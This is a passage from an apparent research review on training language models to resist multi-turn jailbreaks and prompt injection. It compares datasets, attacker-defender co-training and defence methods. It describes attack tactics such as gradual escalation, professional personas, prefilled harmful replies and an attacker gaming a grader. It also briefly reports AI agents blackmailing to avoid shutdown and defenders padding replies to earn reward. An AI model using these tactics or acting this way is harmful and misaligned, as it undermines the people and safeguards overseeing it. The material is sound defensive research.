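The paper gives two sets of figures for Llama-3.1-8B. In the text, X-Teaming succeeded 22.6% of the time after the model was trained on XGuard-Train and 49.1% after it was trained on SafeMTData. In the results table, the rates are 52.2% and 93.7%, labeled as coming from a stronger attack with up to 50 plans per request and ten turns. XGuard-Train gave better protection in both sets, but the stronger attack still succeeded about half the time, even though the model was trained on conversations generated by X-Teaming.

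Narrow coverage is only part of the explanation. In the same paper, Crescendo succeeded 12% of the time against Llama-3-8B trained on SafeMTData, compared with 60% against the untrained model. Crescendo didn't produce that data, so some of the protection carries over to other attacks. Kuo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a monitor on their labelled conversations and used it to warn GPT-4.1. Crescendo's success rate fell from 88% to 18%, but X-Teaming's fell only from 100% to 90%. X-Teaming uses a different style, but it also gets many plans per request and can rewrite messages that fail, so with dozens of attempts it can still beat a defence that stops most single attempts.

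The sets also cover a limited range of topics and tactics. Nearly all of their forbidden requests are for harmful content, such as instructions for crimes or abusive text. The attacks mainly supply background, split up a question or give a respectable reason for asking, and they rarely use moral argument. Of the seven tactics that Li and colleagues list, one is a gradual sequence of harmless-looking steps and another includes emotionally charged framing, but none is friendship or flattery. The sample plans from X-Teaming use characters such as a film director and a museum curator, who have professional reasons for their questions and don't try to befriend the model.

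A tutor trained on these sets would have little practice with the pupil's compliment in the second turn. This may matter little for refusals, since Meincke and colleagues found that praise raised compliance only slightly. The lack of practice matters more for training a model to keep its views under pressure, where the user relies on argument and rapport and may never make a forbidden request.

### Another model's words

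Most of the earlier replies in these datasets come from sources other than the defender. SafeMTData uses replies from DeepSeek, XGuard-Train uses replies from three large commercial and open models, and Red Queen takes its replies from templates. A defender that would have refused in the third turn may therefore still be trained on the sixth turn of the same conversation. The data may also miss the concessions that the defender does make.

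Yan and colleagues provide some evidence that this matters. They generated their data against Llama-3-8B and trained three models on it. The success rate of their own attack fell from 36% to 1.5% on Llama-3-8B and from 44.5% to 5.5% on the larger Llama-3-70B, but only from 78.5% to 47.5% on Qwen2.5-7B. The smaller drop may be because Qwen belongs to a different model family, but it could also be because Qwen was far more vulnerable to begin with. The same training also cut the success rate of Ren and colleagues' attack on Qwen from 57% to 14.5%. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to generate a second dataset against Qwen with the same method and see whether it helped more.

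Other results suggest that another model's replies are a tolerable substitute for those of the model being trained. Training on XGuard-Train made attacks on both Llama and Qwen succeed less often, although neither was among the models targeted in its conversations. The probe study of Crescendo conversations also suggests that what was conceded in the earlier replies matters more than who wrote them.

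Fixed user messages seem to be only somewhat less effective than ones that adapt to the model's replies. When Ren and colleagues sent the messages from self-talk unchanged to five models, the attacks succeeded 72.7% of the time on average, compared with 81.2% when the attacker could revise refused messages. Models evidently answer innocuous questions similarly enough that the next scripted message still fits. Fixed messages might work less well against a defender that has learned to redirect the conversation early, because the next message would no longer follow from its reply. Ma and colleagues list adaptive attackers as a limitation of their work.

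The adaptive methods tend to produce few conversations in which a user keeps pressing after a refusal. When a model refuses, the revising version of Ren and colleagues' attack deletes the exchange and sends a milder message instead. X-Teaming similarly keeps only the highest-scoring version of each exchange in the history. The finished conversations therefore tend to show a model that cooperated at every step. Persistence after a refusal is a large part of ordinary persuasion, but a defender trained on these sets gets few examples of it.

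*MTSA* (2025) also criticises existing datasets for relying on single types of attack and on conversations generated without interaction. It found that an attacker trained only on example attacks ignored the defender's latest reply. *MTSA* therefore trains its attacker to write out its reasoning about the conversation before each message, and keeps improving it alongside the defender.

### How lifelike are simulated persuaders?

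A model that plays a manipulative user has usually had safety training itself. Guo and colleagues note that such models may drop the role or refuse to pursue the harmful goal, so they fine-tune a user model to stay in character during training. Yan and colleagues use Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, a model without safety training, as the attacker. Both approaches make the attacker willing to play the role, but it may not behave like a person.

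*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators of ordinary users with 451 people on 165 customer-service-style tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, too uniform in style, and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. If simulated persuaders share these traits, a defender could look more resistant in testing than it would be against an irritated or inconsistent person.

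In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real conversations in which an assistant had challenged or endorsed the user's position, and had simulators write the user's next message. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Whether it objected depended mostly on whether the assistant was right, which made much less difference to real users. This would be a serious flaw in a simulated persuader, because a person who wants something from the model may keep arguing however good the model's reasons are. Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude came close to real users, so the problem depends on the simulator, and developers can test for it.

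Automated ratings of realism are a poor way to run that test. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a language model rated simulated users higher in quality than a reference set (0.851 compared with 0.772). The developers attribute this partly to longer conversations and partly to the simulators' cooperative, wordy style, which the judge rated as fluent. A better test would give human and simulated persuaders the same goals and the same defender, then compare how often they succeed and what they try after a refusal. None of these three studies does this, since their users had ordinary questions and tasks and no plan to manipulate the model.

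## Does training attacker and defender together help?

A fixed training set starts to go out of date once training changes the defender. *Co-training* keeps the attacks current by training the attacker too. A judge scores conversations between the two models, and both learn from those in which the attacker succeeded. Developers either alternate between training the attacker and the defender or update both after each batch of conversations. Researchers often call co-training *self-play*, especially when one model plays both parts.

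In the maths tutor's case, the attacker might first find that the tutor gives in when a pupil asks it to confirm one line after another. Once the tutor has trained on those conversations, the trick no longer earns the attacker any reward. The attacker's training then favours whatever still works, perhaps posing as a parent who is checking homework, and the tutor trains on those conversations too.

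One formula states the aim:

min_D max_A S(A, D)

S(A, D) is the success rate of attacker A against defender D. A defender's score is its highest S(A, D) across all attackers, and the best defender is the one with the lowest score. Suppose one version of the tutor gives way to flattering pupils 5% of the time and to people claiming to be parents 50% of the time, while another gives way to each 30% of the time. The second version is better by this standard because its score is 30% rather than 50%, even though the first has the lower average.

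In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) prove that a defender which gives its best possible reply to every message is always safe, provided that a safe reply always exists. This is almost true by definition, and they add that computing such a defender exactly is generally intractable for a language model. In practice, developers alternate between updating the attacker and updating the defender, and test how safe the defender has become.

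### Three rounds of MTSA

*MTSA* applies joint training most directly to escalating conversations. It first fine-tunes the attacker, a small open model called Zephyr-7B, on 100 invented attack conversations, chosen from 400 for being the least alike. The defenders are Zephyr-7B itself and Llama-2-7B, both now very old.

Each of the three rounds starts with 600 attack goals and 1,000 harmless prompts. The current attacker pursues each goal against the current defender for at most five turns, reading each reply before writing its next message. The researchers look for turns where the defender replied harmfully and get a safer reply to the same message. In the first round, the defender is too weak to write good alternatives unaided, so they add a safety instruction. In later rounds, they sample several replies instead. They continue the conversation from different replies, score the endings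 for safety and helpfulness, and train the defender towards the reply that led to the better ending.

The researchers train the attacker in a similar way, resampling its weaker messages and using DPO to favour the versions that lead to unsafe endings. They also reward variety so that the attacker does not send the same message every time. The updated attacker and defender then start the next round.

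| | Attacker's average success on six models | Final attacker's success on Zephyr | Final attacker's success on Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 74.5% | 50.5% |
| After round 1 | 58.1% | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| After round 2 | 61.1% | 30.5% | 27.5% |
| After round 3 | 63.9% | 23.5% | 24.0% |

Both the attacker and the defenders improved. The six models in the first column had not gone through the defender's training, so the rise in attack success from 58.1% to 63.9% reflects a better attacker. Most of that rise came from weaker models. Success against Vicuna-7B rose from 51% to 64%, but against GPT-4o it rose only from 65.0% to 66.5%. The defenders improved most in the first round, which accounts for 32 of the 51 points gained on Zephyr. They also became more resistant to attacks from outside the training loop. On Zephyr, the success rate of Ren and colleagues' attack fell from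 43.5% to 12.5%, and that of the Red Queen templates fell from 57.5% to 19.5%.

However, the attacker is most effective early in a conversation. In a longer test, the replies it obtained were most harmful at the third turn, averaging 3.49 out of 5, and had dropped to 2.15 by the eighth. The defenders trained against it therefore got practice at resisting quick escalation, but hardly any at resisting rapport built slowly over many turns.

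### Larger runs, mostly on single messages

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) is by far the largest published experiment. It trained an attacker with roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. The attacker mainly practises *prompt injection*, planting instructions in material a model reads while it works, such as a web page or an email. It receives a goal, such as making an assistant leak a private file, and one place where it may insert text. It can try drafts on the defender and read the responses before submitting a final version. The attacker earns a reward if that version works, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.

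OpenAI then used the attacker's output to train GPT-5.6. That model resisted 95.9% of one difficult class of attack, in which the planted text imitates the model's own private reasoning. GPT-5.1, which predates OpenAI's use of such attackers in training, resisted 5.2%. The two models differ in many other ways, so co-training may not explain the whole improvement.

In some of the training, the attacker steered a harmless conversation towards a forbidden request over several turns. But Wallace and colleagues write that they trained the attacker less on this than on prompt injection, and their main robustness results for GPT-5.6 all concern prompt injection. Those results are good evidence about co-training but provide very little evidence about gradual persuasion.

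Wen and colleagues describe their method as multi-turn, but in their training algorithm the attacker rewrites a request once and the defender answers once. On one set of adversarial single messages, this training cut the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-7B from 36.5% to 2.3%. The training helped much less against the multi-turn X-Teaming attack, where the rate fell from 94.9% to 85.4%. That test is harsh because it counts a success if any of ten strategies works, but the success rate of individual attempts also fell only from 50.7% to 43.0%. The researchers also made a multi-turn version of their attacker by changing its instructions. It is unclear from the paper's main text whether the defender was trained against this version or only tested against it.

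*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) also trains on single messages. Its attacker started without example attacks and learned to reword harmful requests by trial and error. The defender, Llama-3.1-8B, at first complied with nearly every successful rewording, which left GRPO few refusals to learn from. GRPO alone raised the defender's refusal rate on these messages from 0% to 48%. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning on the defender's best refusals, filling the gaps with synthetic ones, to make it refuse more consistently.

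Over three rounds, the average harm score on five unfamiliar attacks fell from 0.479 to 0.272, then 0.162 and 0.115, on a scale from 0 to 1. PAIR, an attack that rewrites its message after seeing the defender's response, was the hardest to stop. Its score fell from about 0.67 to 0.25, while the other four ended below 0.1. Markasserithodi and colleagues call PAIR multi-turn and attribute its remaining success to their training on single messages. The result fits the pattern in *MAGIC*, although PAIR repeatedly revises one request rather than building up a series of small agreements.

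*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) uses multi-turn, adaptive training, but the defender is a *guardrail*, a separate model that approves or rejects each action an AI agent proposes, such as a bank transfer. The guardrail learns by revising a library of written rules, while its parameters stay fixed. The attacker learns the same way, and it gets five consecutive attempts at each goal and reads every rejection message. On new scenarios, the guardrail cut the average attack success rate across three agents from 78.4% to 14.1%.

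In this setup, explaining a refusal can help the attacker. If the tutor tells the pupil that it only checks lines the pupil has written, the pupil can claim to have written the next one. In one comparison, a guardrail with no learned rules let 39.3% of attacks through when it explained its rejections and 30.3% when it always sent the same short message. A patient attacker may likewise learn what to try next from the explained refusals in XGuard-Train.

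### Does the attacker have to learn?

A defender can also improve by training against an attacker that never changes. To show that co-training itself helps, researchers need to compare defenders trained against a learning attacker with defenders trained against a frozen one. *MTSA* reports no such comparison, so some of its gains may come from three rounds of training on fresh conversations rather than from co-training.

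Wallace and colleagues made this comparison in a smaller experiment on conflicting instructions. Defenders trained against an attacker that was also learning became robust faster, and ended up more robust, than those trained against a frozen attacker, even when the frozen attacker could test its drafts on the defender first.

The corresponding experiment in *MAGIC* came out differently. All figures are for Qwen2.5-7B:

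| Attacker during training | Attack success rate | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Win rate on general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 19.8% | 94.5% | 33.2% |
| Frozen after initial training | 12.7% | 81.2% | 23.5% |

Training against the frozen attacker produced the safer defender, but that defender also refused more harmless prompts and gave worse answers in general. The reward may explain this. Wen and colleagues give the attacker the defender's reward with the sign reversed, and half of the training requests are harmless. The attacker is therefore also rewarded when the defender refuses a harmless request, so an attacker that is still being trained can learn to make harmless requests look suspicious. A defender trained against it gets practice at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

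In the guardrail experiments, co-training cut the attack success rate against the guardrail that explains its rejections from 39.3% to 31.1%. The guardrail with a fixed rejection message achieved about the same rate without any training, but agents under attack completed only 58.6% of their legitimate tasks with it, compared with 68.4% with the co-trained guardrail. In both studies, the main benefit of co-training is a defender that is much more useful than a cruder one while being about as strict, or slightly less strict.

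Researchers disagree about whether one model should play both roles. Wen and colleagues use two models, arguing that opposite goals pull the same parameters in opposite directions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use one model for both roles in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, again on single messages. Without the shared model, attacks succeeded more often in all 24 combinations of model and attack that they tested, with PAIR's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B rising from 2.4% to 6.9%. Nobody seems to have run the comparison on long conversations, where the attacker has to plan several turns ahead and the two roles have less in common.

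### Hollow successes

An attacker can learn to raise its score without finding real weaknesses. For example, a simulated pupil could drift to an easier problem and get the tutor to solve that one. Markasserithodi and colleagues guard against this by multiplying two scores, one for getting past the defender and one for staying true to the original request. An attack that scores 0.9 and 0.1 earns 0.09, while one that scores 0.5 on both earns 0.25, even though both pairs of scores have the same average.

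Wallace and colleagues had to block other shortcuts. They rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden material and only asked for a translation, since the answer would give the user nothing new. One of their attackers also found a flaw in a grader. The defender's instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms, so the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grader counted as a violation.

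The attacker's success rate in *CHASE* rose from 51% to 62% and then 76% over the three rounds, but even with its multiplied reward, the average convincingness of the replies it obtained fell from 4.79 to 2.83 and then 2.38 out of 5. Markasserithodi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the attacker needed more attempts to find an opening, though they do not report how many it made.

These figures can also be read differently, with "success" meaning any reply other than a refusal. *CHASE* calculates its harm score by multiplying the share of replies that are not refusals by a measure of how convincing and specific those replies are, and the published numbers fit this formula if "success" is defined that way. On this reading, the defenders refused the attacker less often by the third round, but their answers were much less convincing and specific. The attacker's overall harm score fell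 from 0.47 to 0.22. Either the attacker's requests or the defender's answers had become vaguer, and the averages don't show which.

If developers treat every non-refusal as a failure, they will teach the defender to refuse messages that extract almost nothing. A tutor trained this way might stop giving hints because each hint would count as a failure.

### Why keep old attackers?

Suppose the tutor's first attacker relies on flattery and its second poses as a parent. In the second round, the tutor trains only against the second attacker, so its resistance to flattery may fade. A third attacker can then go back to flattery. The tutor appears to improve against its current opponent in every round, but the two models could be repeating the same attacks and defenses.

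Man and colleagues tested every version of their attacker against every version of their guardrail. The attackers' average success rate fell from 51.0% to 36.5% after the guardrail's first update and to 32.7% after its second. Two more updates did not lower it further, and it stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. The attackers continued to make small gains against the newest guardrail.

No single attacker was strongest against every version of the guardrail. The third version of the attacker did best against the original guardrail and its first two updates, the second did best against the third update, and the fourth did best against the last. A developer who kept only the newest attacker would have missed the one that did best against the third update. These tests used the 65 training scenarios, so a single scenario changes a score by about 1.5 points, and the exact ranking could easily be noise.

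Man and colleagues therefore keep all past versions in a pool. They use the table of success rates to find the mixture of past attackers that is hardest for the existing guardrails, and the mixture of guardrails that is hardest for the attackers. This applies the minimax idea to a finite list of opponents. Each update then draws its opponents from these mixtures, with a small chance of drawing any past version.

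On new scenarios, attacks succeeded 31.1% of the time when the guardrail was trained with the pool, 36.2% when it was trained against only the latest attacker, and 35.8% when it was trained against the original, unchanging attacker. Letting the attacker learn therefore brought no gain in safety without the pool. Man and colleagues trained each variant only once, so the pool's five-point advantage is suggestive at best.

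*MTSA* uses only the newest attacker in each round. Its final attacker did much worse against each successive defender, but the paper does not test whether the first attacker became more effective again against the last defender. Three rounds also left little time for the models to return to earlier strategies.

In the largest experiment, Wallace and colleagues found that later versions of their attacker were better against nearly all versions of the defender, old and new. If that holds generally, a defender can train against the newest attacker alone, without a pool of earlier ones. But their training got variety from another source, because the attacker faced many defenders. In early runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When they trained it against nine frozen defenders, it learned to probe each for weaknesses, and attacks that beat one defender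 often failed against another. Smaller projects that cannot run nine defenders have more reason to keep their old attackers.

Storing the defender's past failures takes fewer resources than storing past attackers. Wang and colleagues keep the messages that beat the defender and replay them during training, favouring those it still handles badly or has rarely seen again. They remove a message once the defender handles it well. Training without replay raised the attack success rate in all 24 combinations of model and attack, for example from 2.4% to 5.5% for PAIR on Qwen2.5-7B.

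Reusing stored attacks works for single messages because a stored message means the same thing whatever the defender has learned since. A stored conversation goes out of date sooner because its later messages may not fit the defender's new replies. An old attacker can adapt to those replies, so for gradual persuasion it is probably worth keeping the attacker itself, even though this takes more resources.

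## Which training method works best?

Most papers test a new method on data made for it, so it is hard to tell whether the method or the data explains the results. Ma and colleagues used the same conversations to train models with six older methods and their own. Their defender, which must state a decision before it replies, had the highest average safe rate on both models they tested. The ranking of the older methods differed between the two models.

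### What each method changes

A developer might have the maths tutor's six-turn conversation, the reply that gave away the answer, and a better reply that offers to check the pupil's next line. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model only on the better reply, so it makes the bad one less likely only where the two replies have different next tokens after the same text, which is mostly at the start.

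Preference optimisation uses both replies. For one pair, DPO minimises

loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the better reply, y⁻ the worse one, π the model in training and π_ref its frozen starting copy. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. The loss depends only on the probability of each whole reply. If training makes the tutor 1,000 times less likely to open the bad reply with "Yes, that's right" and changes nothing else, the difference in brackets grows by about 6.9 and the loss falls. But if the tutor did open that way, it would finish the reply exactly as before. *TRACE*, the contrastive-erasure paper, makes the more general point that a wide margin between two replies does not guarantee a low probability of unsafe text at every later token.

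What a defender learns from reinforcement learning depends mainly on the reward.

X-Boundary trains the model's activations directly. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, combine three losses. The erase loss takes harmful requests with harmful answers and pushes the model's activations away from their original values:

L_erase = average of max(0, cos(new activation, original activation))

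The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so the loss reaches zero once the new activation is at least 90 degrees from the old one. A retain loss penalises changes to the activations for harmless exchanges and for refusals. With both losses, the model learns to represent most of the harmful answers much like refusals.

Erasure also disturbs harmless exchanges whose activations are close to those of harmful ones. For the tutor, one such exchange could be a hint about the problem the pupil wants solved. The third loss pushes the activations for refusals toward right angles with those for these borderline exchanges, so that the model can refuse to give the answer but still give the hint.

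Lu and colleagues tested three training methods on Llama-3-8B. Supervised fine-tuning cut the success rate of Ren and colleagues' attack from 58.5% to 19.5%, DPO cut it to 17.5% and X-Boundary to 16.5%. The methods differed much more in how often the model refused harmless prompts. The average refusal rate across four test sets rose from 9% to 37% with fine-tuning, 27% with DPO and 15% with X-Boundary.

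Part of that advantage comes from X-Boundary's training data, which also includes 500 harmless prompts about sensitive topics. On Qwen2.5-7B, adding these prompts without the third loss cut refusals from 34.0% to 6.3% on a test set from the same source as the prompts. On XSTest, which is handwritten, the prompts cut refusals only from 20.4% to 18.0%, and adding the third loss then cut them to 10.4%.

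### Deciding before replying

Ma and colleagues instruct their defender to write two short lines before every reply. One describes what the user really wants and whether granting it could cause harm. The other labels the request "comply" or "refuse". In the sixth turn, the tutor might write that the pupil wants the final answer, label the request "refuse", and then offer to check the pupil's next line.

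Because the opening of a reply largely determines the rest, Ma and colleagues fill it with a decision that developers can read and train.

They train it with GRPO on the last turn only, using one of two rewards. The simpler one is a rule:

R = 1 if the last label matches the known type of the conversation and the reply is not empty, and 0 otherwise

The reward needs no judge because developers already know each conversation's type, having either built it from a harmful request or taken it from a harmless collection. Without the condition on empty replies, a defender could earn full reward by writing "refuse" and stopping. Ma and colleagues also had to cap the length of each reply separately, because when the limit applied to the whole conversation, the defender padded its easy early replies until it had no room left for the hard ones.

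The other reward comes from a judge, a 13-billion-parameter classifier that reads the conversation and the final reply. In a harmful conversation, the defender earns 1 for refusing or for steering the user towards something harmless. In a harmless one, it earns 1 only for helping. This version adds a third label, "safe-redirect". The rule cannot use that label, because "refuse" and "safe-redirect" would both be acceptable in a harmful conversation and the rule needs a single correct answer.

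### Seven methods on the same data

Half of the training conversations were multi-turn attacks of five kinds, and the other half were harmless conversations of similar form and length. Ma and colleagues tested the defenders on five sets of attacks, two with harmful requests that were not in the training data and three with kinds of attack that were not in it. The human-written attacks, the same set that Li and colleagues collected, were the hardest to resist. The table gives safe rates in per cent.

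| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, human attacks | Qwen3-8B, average | Qwen3-8B, human attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 59.9 | 38.0 | 46.1 | 22.3 |
| Imitation (SFT) | 75.9 | 55.1 | 59.9 | 35.6 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 69.4 | 46.7 | 80.2 | 53.6 |
| MTSA | 69.2 | 47.1 | 84.8 | 70.9 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 67.2 | 45.3 | 85.7 | 61.5 |
| SDGO | 60.6 | 39.1 | 47.9 | 33.0 |
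| X-Boundary | 86.3 | 52.0 | 64.6 | 27.4 |
| Decision format, instructions only | 66.3 | 44.3 | 71.8 | 46.9 |
| Decision format, rule reward | 90.4 | 58.5 | 93.4 | 75.2 |
| Decision format, judge reward | 92.9 | 71.1 | 87.6 | 63.1 |

On Llama, X-Boundary is the best of the older methods and imitation is second, ahead of every method based on preference pairs. On Qwen, the three preference methods do best, and X-Boundary and imitation do much worse. Tuning may explain some of this difference, since several older methods had no effect on Qwen until Ma and colleagues changed their settings. A developer with a third model could not use this table to choose among the older methods.

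X-Boundary's average on Llama also combines uneven results. Its safe rate was at least 95% on both sets of held-out requests, but it did slightly worse than plain imitation on human-written attacks. It seems to have learned the training attacks very well but transferred less of that learning to attacks written by people.

Much of the new method's lead must come from the stated decision and the reward attached to it, because reinforcement learning alone does not explain it. SDGO also uses reinforcement learning (GRPO), rewarding the defender according to its own judgements of what is harmful, but the models it trained had almost the same average safe rates as the untrained models.

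The instructions also raised the safe rate before any training. On Qwen, asking for an assessment and a decision raised the average safe rate by about 26 points, over half of the total gain after training. On Llama, it added only 6 points with the two-label instructions and less than 1 point with the three-label version. The instructions may have helped Qwen more because it can reason privately before writing its assessment and decision, while Llama cannot.

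The evidence for the lead is stronger in some comparisons than in others. With either reward on Llama, and with the rule reward on Qwen, the average is well outside the 95% confidence interval of the best older method. With the judge reward on Qwen, the intervals overlap, and Ma and colleagues call the two methods comparable. On human-written attacks, the rule reward beat imitation on Llama by 3.4 points and MTSA on Qwen by 4.3 points, but either difference could be sampling error. The judge reward's 16-point lead over imitation on Llama is too large to be sampling error.

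The judge reward produced the safer defender on Llama and the rule reward produced the safer one on Qwen, so neither is better in general. Ma and colleagues do not know why the results differed between the models. Both rewards made the defenders refuse more harmless requests.

### What the decision does

Ma and colleagues removed one part of the format at a time and retrained Llama with the judge reward. Removing the decision did more harm than any other change in the study. Safe rates fell on every test set, even though the defender still assessed the user's intent and received the same reward for the same conversations. Removing the assessment instead reduced safety much less, but the defender then refused harmless requests more often.

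They also tried training only the tokens up to and including the decision. This made the defender more resistant without lowering the quality of its answers, though it refused somewhat more often. The reply tokens were not trained, so the safer replies must have followed from the safer decisions.

Ma and colleagues ran a more direct test by overwriting the defender's decision. In 104 attack conversations, they replaced what the defender had written before its last reply with a standard text ending in a label they chose, then let the defender write only the reply.

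When "refuse" was forced on them, even the untrained models gave a safe reply every time. They can therefore already act on such a label but don't tend to choose it. When "comply" was forced on them, the untrained models' safe rate fell sharply, but the trained defenders stayed far safer than their untrained versions. Llama trained with the rule reward was almost as safe as when it made its own decision. If someone inserted "comply" before the tutor's sixth reply, a tutor trained this way would usually still withhold the answer.

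Ma and colleagues conclude that the decision causes the reply. This fits the untrained models well but is only partly right for the trained Llama defender, where changing the label hardly changed the outcome. The decision seems to matter most as a training target. Rewarding the label also makes the reply after it safer, and the reply stays safer even when someone overwrites the label.

The protection weakens when someone else writes the start of the model's reply. Ma and colleagues forced "refuse" and then inserted the first few tokens of a harmful reply. The untrained models lost most of their safety after a handful of tokens. Trained Llama lost it gradually, while trained Qwen was no better than untrained Qwen once the inserted text was long enough. Ordinary users cannot write the start of the model's reply, so this matters mainly where software gives outsiders that access. Random variation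 in output is a smaller worry. When Ma and colleagues sampled 12 replies to each direct harmful request under different settings, the trained models switched to "comply" at most 0.2% of the time.

The other *TRACE*, by Miah and colleagues, supports deciding first, with a more elaborate format. Its defender lists signs of manipulation, such as rapport-building or gradual escalation. It then makes the best case that the user is harmless and the best case that the user is manipulating it, and scores each from 1 to 10. It uses these to derive a risk score from 1 to 5, which determines whether it answers fully, answers with limits or declines. In the tutor's fourth turn, it might note that the pupil is using an earlier confirmation as leverage, still rate an honest request for help as more plausible, and check the line.

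Training Llama-3.1-8B to imitate such reasoning cut its average attack success rate across seven multi-turn attacks from 74.9% to 29.0%, and reinforcement learning then cut it to 14.5%. The same two stages cut Qwen3-8B's rate from 77.0% to 13.8%. On the foot-in-the-door attack, which relies on incremental commitment and was absent from the training data, Llama's rate fell from 80.8% to 20.0%. However, Miah and colleagues added new conversations at the reinforcement-learning stage, so the second improvement may come partly from the data. Unlike Ma and colleagues' rule, their reward bases 40% of its value on a judge's assessment of the reply.

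### Getting more out of single messages

Contrastive erasure trains on just 400 single requests, each with a safe reply and an unsafe one, and changes how much each token counts.

For the safe reply, it compares the original model with a copy whose weights have been edited to suppress refusal. For each token j, r_j is the log-probability the original model gives the token minus the log-probability the copy gives it, so r_j is high for words that only a refusing model would write. The method then works backwards from the end of the reply:

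G_j = r_j + λ · G_{j+1}

For the reply "I cannot help", with r-values of 0.2, 2.0 and 0.5 and a λ of 0.5, G is about 1.3 for "I", 2.3 for "cannot" and 0.5 for "help". "I" has the lowest r-value, but its G is higher than that of "help" because it leads to "cannot". Training gives more weight to tokens with a higher G, so it strengthens the words that set up a refusal as well as the refusal itself.

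For the unsafe reply, the method picks up to ten positions where training has raised the probability of the unsafe token most, or lowered it least. At each position, it trains against that token and the model's ten most likely tokens, to keep the model from swapping one harmful word for another. Some of those tokens may be harmless, and the loss does not guarantee that all of them become less likely. A penalty on large gradients is meant to protect the model's other abilities.

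Older methods trained on the same 400 examples barely changed the attack success rate. Llama-3.1-8B's average rate over seven multi-turn attacks was 59.9% before training, 60.3% after supervised fine-tuning, 58.9% after DPO and 60.9% after X-Boundary. Contrastive erasure lowered it to 27.1%. The weighting of the safe reply contributed most to this reduction. Adding it to ordinary DPO cut the rate from 58.9% to 41.3% and lengthened training by only about two minutes.

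X-Boundary's failure here is consistent with its developers' own results. On Qwen2.5-7B, an erasing method trained on single messages let through 63.0% of Ren and colleagues' attacks, and adding multi-turn examples cut that to 15.5%. X-Boundary evidently needs multi-turn training examples, while contrastive erasure can remove about half of the risk without them.

The 27.1% is probably optimistic, because the developers explored settings on Llama using the same attacks they report. The rate also depends considerably on λ, rising to 43.6% with λ at 0 and 40.3% with λ at 0.9. On the larger Qwen-3.6-27B, which used similar settings without its own search, contrastive erasure cut the untrained model's rate from 47.1% to 34.4%, a smaller improvement than on Llama, while every older method raised it to at least 54.7%. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts on Llama also rose, from 5.5% to 17.2%.

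Neither paper tests the other's method, so it is unknown whether contrastive erasure would work as well as a stated decision if both used the same training conversations.

### Values or only a classification?

The rule reward checks only a one-word label, so a defender can earn it by giving the correct label even if its assessment of the user is wrong. Removing the assessment also did little harm to safety. Both facts suggest that the defender learns mainly to sort conversations into two kinds.

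The sorting generalizes fairly well. Llama trained with the rule reward was safe in 96.6% of conversations from one set of unfamiliar attacks, so it had learned to resist more than the five kinds of attack in its training data. But it was safe in only 58.5% of conversations with human-written attacks. A model that understood why it should refuse would presumably do better when people try something new, although people also exploit mistakes unrelated to values.

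*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that training cannot make the actions of AI agents that act for users safe if the input does not show what the user intends or is authorised to do, because the model can then learn only surface features that tend to go with safety. The tutor has this problem when a user claims to be a parent checking homework. A real parent and a pupil pretending to be one can write exactly the same words, so no labels can teach the tutor to tell them apart. It needs a response that is acceptable in both cases, such as explaining the method without giving the answer.

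Training a model on the reasons for good behaviour may reduce misconduct more than training it on the behaviour alone. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could, for example, blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of good behaviour in similar dilemmas cut its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

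A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users on their own dilemmas, worked equally well and led to better behaviour in a broader assessment. Much of the effect came from having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit a written statement of its principles. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues did not test gradual persuasion, but their results suggest rewarding the defender for the quality of its assessment as well as its label, and testing whether the defender then resists human attackers better.

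Correct labels also don't determine which value a model learns. In one experiment, Anthropic first trained two models on documents that explained the same cheese preferences, by affordability for one model and by pro-American values for the other. It then trained both models on identical examples of those preferences. Afterwards, each model generalised in line with the reason in its documents.

However, changing a model's general disposition is no substitute for training it to refuse. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) tested whether reducing a model's sycophancy would also make it refuse more harmful requests. In one model, the training reduced sycophancy by 62.0% relative to ordinary fine-tuning but increased refusals by only 2.1%.

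For a fixed rule like the tutor's, the developer may need only a good classification. The rule reward works because someone knows before the conversation starts how it should end. When a user argues that the model should change its opinion, the right outcome depends on whether the arguments are good, so nobody can label it in advance.

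## Should each turn be rewarded, or the whole conversation?

When the maths tutor gives away the answer in the sixth turn, its developer could blame that reply or an earlier concession. Working out which reply is responsible is called credit assignment. Where the developer places the reward determines which replies the training changes.

### Four ways to place the reward

Suppose a judge scores the reply in each turn t, with r_t = 1 if the reply is acceptable and r_t = 0 if it is not. Developers can turn these scores into a training signal in several ways.

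- A *final-turn reward* trains only the last reply, using its score.
- An *own-turn reward* trains every reply, each on its own score r_t.
- A *summed reward* trains every reply on its own score plus all later ones, r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T, where T is the last turn.
- A *windowed reward* adds only the next K scores to the reply's own. With K = 0 it equals the own-turn reward, and with a large K it equals the summed reward.

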